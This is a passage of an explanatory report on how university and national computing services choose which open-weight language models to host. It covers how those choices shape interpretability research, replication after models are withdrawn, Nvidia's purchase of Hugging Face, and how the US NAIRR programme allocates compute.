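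Some of the names had stayed the same but referred to newer models. In November "qwen3" meant a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and in May it meant one with 397 billion. The name "olmo" had moved from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3.1. A researcher who reran an unchanged script using either name would have reached a different model. Michaelov and colleagues described this versioning problem in commercial products, and open weights solve it only if the operator keeps serving the same weights or the user checks which ones are behind the name. NHR@FAU also replaced the weights behind its DeepSeek-V4-Flash entry on 1 August 2026, although it recorded the change in its changelog.

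NRP takes reproducibility into account. It recommends gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 for research that needs a fixed version, and calls gpt-oss-120b a candidate for long-term support. Clemson already has a long-term support category. Its staff promise at least two weeks' notice before retiring such a model and never retire one in the middle of a semester. The minimum notice for an ordinary "active" model is one week.

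Unusually, Clemson University also lets users run models it has retired, so that researchers can replicate earlier work. A retired model stays offline until a user requests it, then runs until nobody is using it. The service is in beta, and its staff warn that they may have to adjust these rules. The policy is a good compromise because a retired model takes up only disk space, not scarce GPU memory, until someone requests it.

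NRP also lets users deploy their own model if the operator's list doesn't suit them. This gives them more freedom than suggesting a model to the operator, but they have to find enough GPUs and keep the model running themselves. NRP's instructions cover vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving text. To study activations, the doctoral student would need different software as well as 840 GB of GPU memory.

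### Sponsors in Erlangen and office hours in Trondheim

At NHR@FAU, funding largely determines which models remain available. The centre reserves the right to change its models at its "sole discretion", but it has no funding for the service's hardware and adds a model only if someone sponsors the machines. A research group in Würzburg pays for gpt-oss-120b, and one at Hof University of Applied Sciences pays for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The director's budget covers two Qwen models.

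In June 2026 the centre was also running five larger or newer models without sponsors, for evaluation only. They included Kimi K2.6 (a trillion parameters), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion) and MiniMax-M3 (440 billion). On 22 June it turned off most of its unsponsored models. MiniMax-M3 had arrived a week earlier. Staff had announced the cut in mid-May, but five weeks' notice is not long enough for a typical research project.

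Sponsorship also affects who can use the remaining models. Members of sponsoring groups have first priority, followed by people at Bavarian universities when there is capacity. The centre considers applications from other academics case by case and warns them to expect a refusal. When the sponsors' own use grew in late June, staff tightened the limits on users at their own university. Giving sponsors priority seems fair because they pay, and the service would have fewer models without them. But a group that can afford several H100s helps decide which models everyone else can use, whether or not its model is the most useful for research.

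NTNU has much more hardware than NDIF. It gives Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.3 four Nvidia B300 GPUs each, or 1,152 GB of memory per model, which is slightly more than the total on NDIF's largest node, an H200 system. Students at NTNU can therefore query a trillion-parameter model that stays loaded all day, but the service doesn't let them see its activations. NDIF, which is based in the US, does give users access to activations.

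NTNU's list includes the licence and country of origin of every model but no reasons for choosing them. Three of the 11 models come from Norway, including one that NTNU helped to develop, so support for Norwegian was probably a consideration. Two others carry a "demo" label, which means staff may update or remove them without notice.

The same models power the university's general chatbot, which slows down under heavy research use. Staff therefore ask researchers to run large jobs between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. or at weekends. The default limit on Kimi K2.6 and gpt-oss-120b is 20 requests a minute. At that rate, a refusal test with 10,000 single prompts would take about eight hours and twenty minutes, so it would fit into one night.

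### Who can load a model on NDIF

NDIF opens all its hosted models to the public. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, a researcher who registers for a free key can use any model listed on the status page.

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives examples of a wider range of models than a typical chat service offers. They include Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, and GPT-J, a small language model from 2021. Few people would choose GPT-J as an assistant today, but it is useful to interpretability researchers because they can compare a new method with published results from earlier experiments on it.

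Researchers' freedom to choose NDIF models beyond this list depends on who may trigger on-demand loading, which models qualify, and how long a model stays loaded. NDIF's introductory guide covers none of these. If anyone with an NDIF key can load any compatible model, researchers effectively choose for themselves, within the limits of the hardware, but staff still decide which models are added if they must approve each request.

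NDIF will probably restrict which models it loads. It could reasonably refuse a request because loading one large model can displace another, or because a new architecture may need work first. Published rules would at least let a student find out whether her model might be accepted before she designed an experiment around it.

### What a good assistant and a good research subject have in common

The five general-purpose services have a good reason for their choices, because most of their users want an assistant. Jetstream2 suggests using its models for programming, literature reviews, proofreading and tutoring. The National Research Platform's *Frontier open-weight LLMs, hosted on the NRP* lists uses such as coding in classrooms, analysing documents and finding out why a computing job failed.

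The National Research Platform's descriptions of its models reflect these uses. In May 2026 it listed ten models, not counting one that only turns text and images into numbers for searching. It recommended five of the ten for agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects programs with little supervision. It also emphasized models' ability to use tools such as search engines and calculators, to handle long inputs, and to run on few GPUs. One of gpt-oss-120b's listed strengths is that it runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU.

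Operators with similar priorities tend to pick the same models, even without coordinating. Jetstream2, NRP, NTNU and NHR@FAU have all hosted gpt-oss-120b. This overlap gives researchers fewer models to choose from than four separate services could offer.

For testing refusals these lists are quite good. The models are recent and capable, many people use them, and access through the universities' services is often free. Someone who studies how a model works internally might want something that would make a poor assistant:

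- **A base model.** This is a model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Comparing the two versions can show whether a representation of deception was there before that training or appeared because of it. Jetstream2 and NRP favour the finished assistants. In 2024 Jetstream2 warned that its instruction-trained model might be bad at simply continuing a text, which is what a base model does.
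- **Training checkpoints.** An early checkpoint usually performs worse than the finished model, so nobody who wants help with an essay would ask for one.
- **A deliberately flawed model.** Researchers can train a model to lie in certain situations and then check whether their probe catches it. Because they created the flaw, they know what the right answer is. An operator who judges models by the quality of their replies would have no reason to host one.

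NRP recommends Olmo, a fully open model, to people who need a transparent and auditable model. But it hosted only an instruction-trained version, and it had OLMo 2 and then Olmo 3.1 under evaluation, never among its main models. The reason may be low demand, since a service that counts its users will favour the models most of them want. Olmo accepts shorter inputs than NRP's other language models and has no reasoning mode.

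Some users judge the models' scientific value themselves. ESIIL's *Available Models*, a guide from an environmental data centre at the University of Colorado Boulder, describes models on NRP as different research instruments. It grades their openness and advises readers to treat some of them as black boxes. The guide helps scientists choose among the models NRP offers, but it can't add models to the service.

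### Hugging Face as the common supplier

Operators usually get model weights from Hugging Face, which holds more than 3 million models. NHR@FAU states that it downloads its models there, and NRP links each of its models to a Hugging Face page. Hugging Face and the models' developers therefore have some influence over which models an operator can easily host.

Other people who upload to the site also have influence, because an operator short of memory often downloads a compressed copy that one of them made. In 2024 Jetstream2 ran an 8-bit copy, made by Neural Magic, of Nvidia's version of a Meta model. NRP's copy of GLM-5.1 was a 4-bit version from the user community, so a researcher who used it there and cites "GLM-5.1" is reporting on that version.

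In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* breaks this down into a base price of roughly $11.9 billion and up to $1 billion in shares to retain staff. In early December regulators still had to clear the sale, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

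Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to the whole industry and keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". It says developers won't have to use Nvidia's processors and the site will still support other companies' chips and cloud services. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told CNBC that he wanted it to remain a neutral platform within Nvidia, DW reported.

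These promises address the most obvious worry, that Nvidia could use the site to sell more of its own chips. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) describes a less obvious one, that models designed for Nvidia's processors could become the easiest to publish and use, even if nobody banned rival hardware. For a university whose cluster has AMD processors, like the one in Erlangen where the eDIF team worked, that could mean more work to run each new model.

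Nvidia also supplies more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else, including over 500 models. After the sale, it would own the site where operators look for models and compete with the other suppliers on it. It could favour its own models in search results or recommendations without removing anyone else's, although there is no evidence that it plans to.

US Department of Justice officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI and how Nvidia might use the site to harm rivals, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The report stresses that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

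Promises about a company's future also depend on who runs it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent supporter of open weights, left his post on 12 November 2026, and in response Delangue pledged to "keep fighting for open-source AI", as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported. According to EconoTimes, the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, but until then outsiders could not be sure that Nvidia's next leader would share his views.

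The immediate risk to academic researchers is small. An operator that has already downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens to the original page, and a developer can publish weights elsewhere. Obscure models are more vulnerable, because a checkpoint or a deliberately flawed model may exist only on Hugging Face. Nvidia's announcement contains no commitment about how long such files will stay available.

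## How the choice of hosted models affects what gets studied

Hosting a model makes it cheaper to study. If researchers therefore favor hosted models, a few operators' choices will influence much of what the field learns, and general claims about "language models" will rest on a small number of systems. But researchers might choose the same models regardless of what the operators host, and findings from a few models might hold for the rest anyway.

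The effect should also depend on a model's size. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, runs on a laptop, so hosting it saves researchers almost nothing. Hosting Llama 3.1 405B means they don't need about $300,000 worth of processors of their own. Operators should therefore have the most influence over research on the largest models, but most of the evidence about concentration comes from small ones.

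### Which models researchers have studied

To support their case for NDIF, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a 2024 survey of interpretability research and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. They looked up each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing earns 25 per cent. In 60.6 per cent of the papers written since February 2023, that model scored below 40 per cent. Much better open-weight models had come out in the meantime, so the team suggests that engineering and infrastructure may have held researchers back.

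The count describes the field in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was the leading open-weight model. Some of the scores are estimates, because not every model had a recorded result. A low score doesn't show that a researcher wanted a bigger model and couldn't get one, since a small model is often enough to test a method.

Research on grammar was even more concentrated on a few models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles from before August 2025 that tested what language models know about syntax. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounted for 30 per cent of the results, or 58 per cent with its variants included. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) accounted for 62 per cent.

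Most of those results come from models like BERT, which read a sentence in both directions at once. GPT-2 and today's chatbots instead predict the next token from the text before it. Only 13 per cent of the studies compared the two types. Graichen and colleagues think researchers favoured BERT because it came out early, performed well and suited many research questions. They add that the choice of models has been getting broader.

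Running BERT doesn't require a shared supercomputer, since its standard version is slightly smaller than GPT-2 small. A field can therefore settle on a few models without an operator choosing them.

*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, used a language model to extract 1,026 findings from papers at the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. In the 2025 papers, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families received the most attention among language models. This ranking is a rough guide, because the catalogue covers only the 15 per cent or so of papers that a scoring system rated most relevant, and another language model checked the extractions.

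GPT is on that list even though most models in the family are closed. *Modelpedia* classes most of the findings as correlational, meaning that researchers measured something without changing anything inside the model. Many of them evidently accepted black-box access to a model that was easy to reach through an API. This fits the idea that convenient access attracts research, but GPT models also have an enormous number of users, which is a good reason to study them.

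Small models were still common in 2026. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used models with 2 to 9 billion on a single 48 GB GPU. These are only two examples, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) observes that much interpretability research relies on small models and simplified tasks, and warns that the findings may not transfer to realistic settings.

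### Tools, habit and cost

A researcher may choose a model because other people have already built tools for it. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder. A single number in a model's activations usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things, which makes the activations hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts a layer's activations, a, into a much longer list, f, in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the activations from that list as â. Training typically minimises

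‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises long lists of non-zero entries, and λ sets the balance between them. If training goes well, many entries correspond to something a person can recognise. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *Murano*, for example, fed a model six sentences containing the word "California" and looked for the entries that were most active on that word.

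A sparse autoencoder fits only the model and layer whose activations it was trained on. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers had made the method work on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, but few models have a published set of autoencoders. Google's Gemma 2 has one, called Gemma Scope. Researchers who study Gemma 2 can download these autoencoders, while those who prefer a model without a published set have to collect its activations and train their own.

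*Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, reports using the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 because it allowed fast iteration and worked with Gemma Scope and a program for tracing circuits. The experiment required 720 separately fine-tuned copies of the model, which would have been prohibitively expensive with a 405-billion-parameter model, whether or not it was hosted.

General software also narrows the choice. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that TransformerLens, a popular library for reading and changing activations, needs separate support for each architecture. Their program, Murano, builds on NNsight and supports more architectures, but they demonstrated it on GPT-2 small, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 2B, partly because they were repeating earlier studies.

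Habit and comparability between studies probably also affect which models researchers choose. Hosting a large model doesn't guarantee that many people will study it. In the eDIF pilot, which was small, participants used the 70B model only occasionally.

Operators also respond to researchers, as the eDIF team did when it swapped models to suit particular experiments. If hosted models were studied more than others, that could be because operators had chosen the models researchers already wanted to study.

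None of these studies isolates the effect of hosting, and authors rarely explain in their papers why they chose a model. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a review of research from a different field, covers 28 papers that used OpenAI's models. Most authors in the review gave no reason for their choice or just called those models the state of the art. The most direct evidence remains Bucknall and Trager's interviews, in which more than half of the researchers said that access determined their choice of projects.

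A better test would count the interpretability papers on a large model before and after NDIF began hosting it, and compare the change with that for a similar model that no service offered. The two models might still differ in popularity, which could explain both the hosting and the papers. An operator with several suitable candidates and room for only one could avoid this problem by choosing at random and counting the papers that followed.

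Hosting seems unlikely to have contributed much to the popularity of BERT, GPT-2 or small Gemma models. It probably matters a great deal for models that a university laboratory can't run, because most academics could not examine their internals without a host. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

### Do circuits in one model appear in others?

Concentrating research on a few models does little harm if findings about them hold for other models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compares the problem of generalising across models to one in psychology, where researchers long drew conclusions about the human mind from studies of English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. Psychologists at least know which population they want to describe, but Trott argues that interpretability researchers can't yet say what a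 representative sample of language models would be.

He also asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. Their parts might do the same job, sit in the same position, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar geometric patterns in the weights. A finding could carry over from one model to another in one of these respects but not in another.

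Trott tested two of them, position and timing, on attention heads. An attention head is a component that determines how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. Some heads attend mainly to the token immediately before the current one. For a sentence of n tokens, he measured this tendency as

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to its predecessor. He calculated R for every head in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions that differed in their random starting point, and he examined 16 checkpoints of each.

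Strong attention to the previous token appeared at a similar point in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all of them explained 95 per cent of the variation. This attention appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger in the larger models. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between models of different sizes. Trott's results therefore only partly supported the idea of shared mechanisms, even though the models had the same training data and similar designs, which should have made shared mechanisms easier to find.

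Other studies compare circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a particular behaviour. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models shared 52 to 82 per cent of their structure. The paper warns against calling such patterns universal without much broader evidence.

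*Beyond Patching* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M, which is nearly the same size. Across 12 tasks, the circuits fell into similar groups in both models, except that the circuit for recalling a person's profession resembled the circuits for working out whom "he" or "she" refers to in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia. Components that served many tasks were in the early layers of GPT-2 small and in the middle and late layers of Pythia. Circuits within a group were also less similar in Pythia, where similarity peaked at about 0.4 instead of 0.6, although noisier measurements may explain some of that difference.

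Location also varied between larger families. *What, Where, and How* (2026) searched two models for representations of the structure of computer code, such as loops, and found them in early layers of a DeepSeek model and late layers of a Qwen model. A researcher who had studied only the DeepSeek model would have known what to look for in the Qwen model, but would have looked in the wrong layers.

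Some of these differences may come from the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the surface features of a task, such as the number of people in a sentence, while keeping the task the same. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit for one variant explained the other, but not the reverse. If a circuit can fail when the wording changes, a researcher who finds a difference between two models has to check that both received the same prompts.

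### Steering methods and probes

Steering methods change a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. If they worked on all models, people could use them widely, for example to make models more truthful. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three well-known methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The teams that invented the methods had each tested them on only a handful of models.

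One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the probability of each possible next word at an earlier layer and at the last layer, and favours words whose probability has risen. Its inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama. It raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26 to 32 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Da Silva and colleagues tried nine more models. Accuracy rose in one, stayed the same in five and fell in three, including Qwen 2 72B, where it dropped from 44 to 39 per cent.

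DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. Da Silva and colleagues plotted the probabilities of right and wrong answers and found that both generally jumped at the same layer, so the earlier layers offered little useful contrast.

The other two methods are meant to replace examples in a prompt. A user who wants a model to name capitals might normally show it five pairs such as "France, Paris" before asking about another country. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on such prompts. The researcher adds it to the model's activations when the prompt contains no examples. To use a task vector, she copies one layer's activations from a prompt with examples and pastes them into a prompt without any.

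Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks. For each model and task, they measured how much of the model's five-example accuracy the vector could recover.

| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of combinations | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
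| Task vector, best layer found | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that many of the failures came from settings chosen for other models. In GPT-J, function vectors needed only about ten attention heads to reach their full effect. For naming capitals in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method had no useful effect until Da Silva and colleagues used 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. The GPT-J results had reasonably suggested that a few heads produce most of the effect, but this did not hold for Mistral.

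Small models can also make a method look worse than it is. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, so a team limited to smaller models might have abandoned the method.

Da Silva and colleagues could not explain the variation. They found no consistent link to the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary or other features of a model's design. They suspected that a second stage of training on higher-quality text had made DoLa ineffective, but OLMo was the only model whose public checkpoints let them test this. The OLMo results did not support the idea, but they were reluctant to reject it based on one model.

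Researchers also can't apply a deception probe fitted to one model directly to another, because the two models represent information with different sets of numbers. They have to fit a new probe and check whether the method works again. Boxo and colleagues' probes, for example, worked on larger models but failed on the smallest ones.

These experiments suggest that similar mechanisms often appear in different models, but their location and details vary a lot, as does the success of steering methods. A finding from a hosted Llama model is therefore a good hypothesis about the doctoral student's model. Anyone who wanted to safeguard a model with a probe or steering method would need to test it again on that model.

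### Why it helps to share a few models

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) argues for using GPT-2 small in research much as biologists use mice. The study tests whether models learn real languages more easily than artificial ones that humans supposedly couldn't learn. GPT-2 small is cheap, and researchers can control its training precisely. It is also weak, which the paper considers an advantage because a powerful model might memorise an impossible language and hide any natural preference.

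The paper also claims that results from GPT-2 small transfer easily to most other language models. The experiments on circuits and steering make this hard to accept. The paper's other arguments are more convincing because they concern what a researcher can learn about GPT-2 small itself.

Shared models also let researchers check each other's work. In 2023 Wang and colleagues described how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John gives someone a drink. They identified three attention heads that help to supply "Mary" and others that support or oppose them. Three years later, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same heads and found that the original three again had the strongest effects in favour of "Mary".

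Some other results were less clear. Wang and colleagues had found a second group of heads that influence the first three, but Bayat Makou and colleagues could confirm this for only two of the three. When they replaced the outputs of all three heads with their averages, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" rose only from 3.484 to 3.520, so this test did not show that the model depends on those heads. If they had used a different model, they couldn't have known whether such discrepancies came from the model or from the original analysis.

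*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of how models handle false statements, first using the original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and then Llama 3.1 8B. Reproducing the original results first makes it easier to attribute any later difference to the new model.

All three of those models fit on one large GPU. To study a model of several hundred billion parameters in the same way, most academics would need a service that hosts it and gives access to its internals. Researchers chose GPT-2 small as a standard test subject because it suited their experiments. For the largest models, the operators of these services choose, and their lists show that they mostly look for models that make good assistants.

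### When OpenAI withdrew Codex

Research that concentrates on a few models is also vulnerable to their removal. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, a family of closed models that wrote computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported that Codex had featured in about a hundred academic papers. A search found 96 preprints that mentioned it in their abstracts, which was probably an undercount.

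OpenAI's notice about Codex, which a user copied into the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, listed four models and described Codex as a free, limited beta. OpenAI told customers to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo because newer models had become better at programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* also said the switch would probably improve results. AI Snake Oil replied that GPT-3.5 was worse than Codex in some settings.

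For a replication, it hardly matters which model is better. If a researcher repeats a Codex experiment on GPT-3.5 and gets a different result, she can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model caused the difference.

After the criticism, OpenAI said researchers could still apply for temporary access, but it did not explain who would qualify or how long approval would take. Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models through its cloud, and customers who had set up the main Codex model there before 6 July 2023 could keep it until 5 July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. After 23 March, scientists could therefore still use Codex to check a paper only if OpenAI approved their application or they had access through Microsoft.

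OpenAI now gives more warning before it shuts down a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, though a preview model may get only two weeks. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025, to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. That is about one month longer than Jetstream2 hosted DeepSeek R1. Six months' notice may be enough to finish an experiment, but it won't help a researcher who wants to repeat the experiment two years later.

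### Replication with open weights

An exact replication needs the same weights at the same precision, the same prompts and the same rule for picking words. Michaelov and colleagues note that hardware and software versions can also change a model's behaviour. They advise researchers to report these details, along with where and when they downloaded the model, and to keep a copy of the weights if they have the storage space.

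Bayat Makou and colleagues could repeat part of a 2024 study of how Llama 2 13B represents true and false statements because the weights were still available. The original researchers had found a direction in the model's activations that separated true statements from false ones. Adding this direction while the model judged false statements closed 85 per cent of the gap between its scores for false and true statements. Bayat Makou and colleagues got 88 per cent. In a separate comparison of probes, their accuracies differed from the original ones by up to 10.5 percentage points, even though the model was the same.

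Software can be an obstacle even when a model's weights haven't changed. Da Silva and colleagues left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of their task-vector experiments because different versions of Hugging Face's software stored intermediate results and split text into tokens differently. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* reports that many of the scripts in the original study's code needed substantial changes before they would run.

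Losing access to a closed model can also limit research on open ones. In one version of TruthfulQA, models write their own answers and a grader based on GPT-3 scores them. OpenAI no longer offers that grader, so Da Silva and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, even though every model they were testing was open-weight.

When OpenAI withdrew Codex, outsiders had no weights to fall back on. DeepSeek R1's weights remained available after Jetstream2 stopped hosting the model in May 2026, so anyone with enough GPU memory could still run it. But few laboratories have a machine that can, and researchers who relied on a shared service for that reason are not much better off than the Codex users were, unless they find another host.

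A researcher who needs only text from a model can probably pay a commercial provider, though she should check whether it runs the model at the same precision. An interpretability experiment is harder to move to another service, because few let users read and change activations. If she used NNsight, she can at least publish the saved experiment with her paper. Another researcher can then submit it to NDIF, if NDIF still offers the model.

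## How public research compute is allocated and who sets the terms

A researcher who wants to study a model that no shared service offers can apply for time on a public supercomputer and run the model herself. In the United States she would probably apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) that began as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR gives researchers free use of supercomputers that the federal government already supports, along with computing time, credits and software from companies and non-profit organisations.

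By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. A project can receive time on GPUs, access to models that someone else runs, or credits to spend with an AI company, and a different party chooses the model in each case.

### One project's path through NAIRR

Suppose the doctoral student's research group applies for enough computing time to run her model of roughly 420 billion parameters. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) states that the project must involve AI and that everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Users need US citizenship for only a few of the machines.

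The proposal can be up to three pages long and covers the scientific goal, the computing resources, the technical help the group needs and the team's experience. Applicants must say which models their work requires and how they will get them running. Applicants choose the model at this stage, although reviewers may doubt that they can run it.

She also has to show how she calculated her request. Her model's 840 GB of weights would fit on twelve H100s with 120 GB to spare. If she expected to use those GPUs for 200 hours, she would ask for 2,400 GPU hours, and she would need test runs or earlier work to justify the 200-hour estimate.

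At least two reviewers read each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, is feasible and ready to start, and needs NAIRR's resources. They also consider whether the team has relevant experience and whether the resource estimate is sound. Dahan and colleagues warn that proposals often fail to show that the team can work at the scale it asks for. This test is sensible, but it disadvantages groups that have only run small models when they first apply to run a large one. NAIRR now offers such groups a start-up allocation on a single resource for up to three months to run the necessary tests, with a decision within two weeks.

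The student's topic should help her, because one of NAIRR's six focus areas includes improving AI "interpretability, security and trust". But that area also covers AI methods for scientific discovery in general. Dahan and colleagues mention no share of computing time reserved for safety research, so her proposal competes with projects on medical imaging and computer simulation.

Proposals that pass review go to a matching committee, which decides who gets which machine. Every organisation that supplies resources, including the companies, has a representative on it. The committee can change the amount of time awarded or assign a different resource, and the choice of resource matters a great deal for a very large model. Delta, the supercomputer that NDIF runs on, is part of NAIRR and has 400 A40 GPUs with 48 GB each. The weights of the student's model would fill 18 of these GPUs across at least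 five servers, which would make her experiment slower and harder to set up.

NAIRR announces awards within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. The group then has up to 12 months to use its computing time. It must report on its progress and make its results openly available. NAIRR publishes the lead researcher's name with details of the award.

### GPU time, hosted models and credits

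| What the researcher receives | Examples in NAIRR | Who chooses the model | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | Federally supported supercomputers; donated H100 hours | The researcher | Yes, once she has the model running |
| Use of a hosted list | Groq, SambaNova | The operator | Only if the operator provides it |
| Credits for a company's own models | OpenAI, Anthropic | The company | No |

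GPU time gives a student the most freedom. She can load a base model, an early checkpoint or a model she has trained to lie, and no operator can replace it during her project.

NAIRR also seems to have enough hardware for an experiment like hers. The five federally supported systems that Dahan and colleagues class as having H100s or Nvidia's related Grace Hopper chips have 1,360 of these GPUs in total, and she needs twelve. Voltage Park, a cloud company, has promised NSF a million H100 hours, enough for more than 400 projects of her size. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's total computing power was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. By its estimate, all the time NAIRR had allocated would have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. That much compute could still support a lot of research on models that other people have trained.

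The engineering that a shared service's staff would otherwise do is the harder part. Applicants can ask a computing centre's staff for help, and some centres collaborate on research, but an award of GPU hours doesn't include an engineer's time. GPU time is therefore likely to widen the choice of models mainly for groups that already have someone who can do this work.

When researchers use a hosted model service, the operator does the engineering and also picks the models. Groq, a chip company, offered its service to up to ten research teams. SambaNova offered a hosted environment for experimenting with ready-made language models and fine-tuning them. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed four model services: Anthropic, Groq, OpenAI and SambaNova's SambaCloud. None was built for interpretability. NDIF was not on the list, even though it runs on a supercomputer that NAIRR allocates, so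 a student who wanted its kind of access would have to find it separately.

Credits for a company's own models narrow a researcher's choice of model the most. According to NSF's brochure *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, researchers apply for API access to certain models through the same process they use for computing time. Credits suit a study of refusals in a particular commercial product. But a researcher studying how language models in general respond to pressure could use any capable model, and she has a financial reason to use the one whose developer gave her credits.

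### Who runs NAIRR and who pays for it

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure (Government Executive, 2026). On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre for it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center and will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*).

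The funding call for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) provides $7 million a year. According to GrantExec's summary of the call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money covers operations, management and coordination but can't be used for research or to buy infrastructure such as GPUs. The new centre will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply machines. NAIRR will still depend on those organisations for its computing power.

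Federal officials hold the top positions in the NAIRR Pilot. Its Steering Committee has a representative from each federal agency that contributes resources, and it appoints members to a Program Management Office. The office recruits partners and writes the policies on allocations and on what partners may do. An Allocations Working Group runs the reviews and tracks usage. Neither the committee nor the office has seats for the researchers who use the machines.

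Researchers may have more opportunity to give their views to the operations centre, which must set up a user forum and other feedback channels, though Bruch does not mention giving users a vote. The centre will also add AI models to NAIRR alongside computing and data, so someone will have to decide which ones. The University of California San Diego, home of the San Diego centre, also leads the National Research Platform, whose staff already choose the models it hosts. If NAIRR's portal sent researchers to those models, a small group of staff would influence the choice of models at universities across the country.

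NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law. Earlier in 2026, senators reintroduced a bill to establish it, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. A House bill, H.R. 2385, would put a NAIRR steering subcommittee inside an interagency committee, so federal agencies would remain in charge.

The pilot's budget is unclear. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of the agency's budget request for the 2026 financial year, asked for $655 million for AI and said NSF would continue to support the pilot, but gave no separate amount for it. NSF's overall funding is also uncertain. The White House requested $3.9 billion for 2026 and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. For 2027 the White House again requested about $4 billion. Congress may reject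 that too, but a computing centre can't easily plan a purchase when its main funder might lose half its budget.

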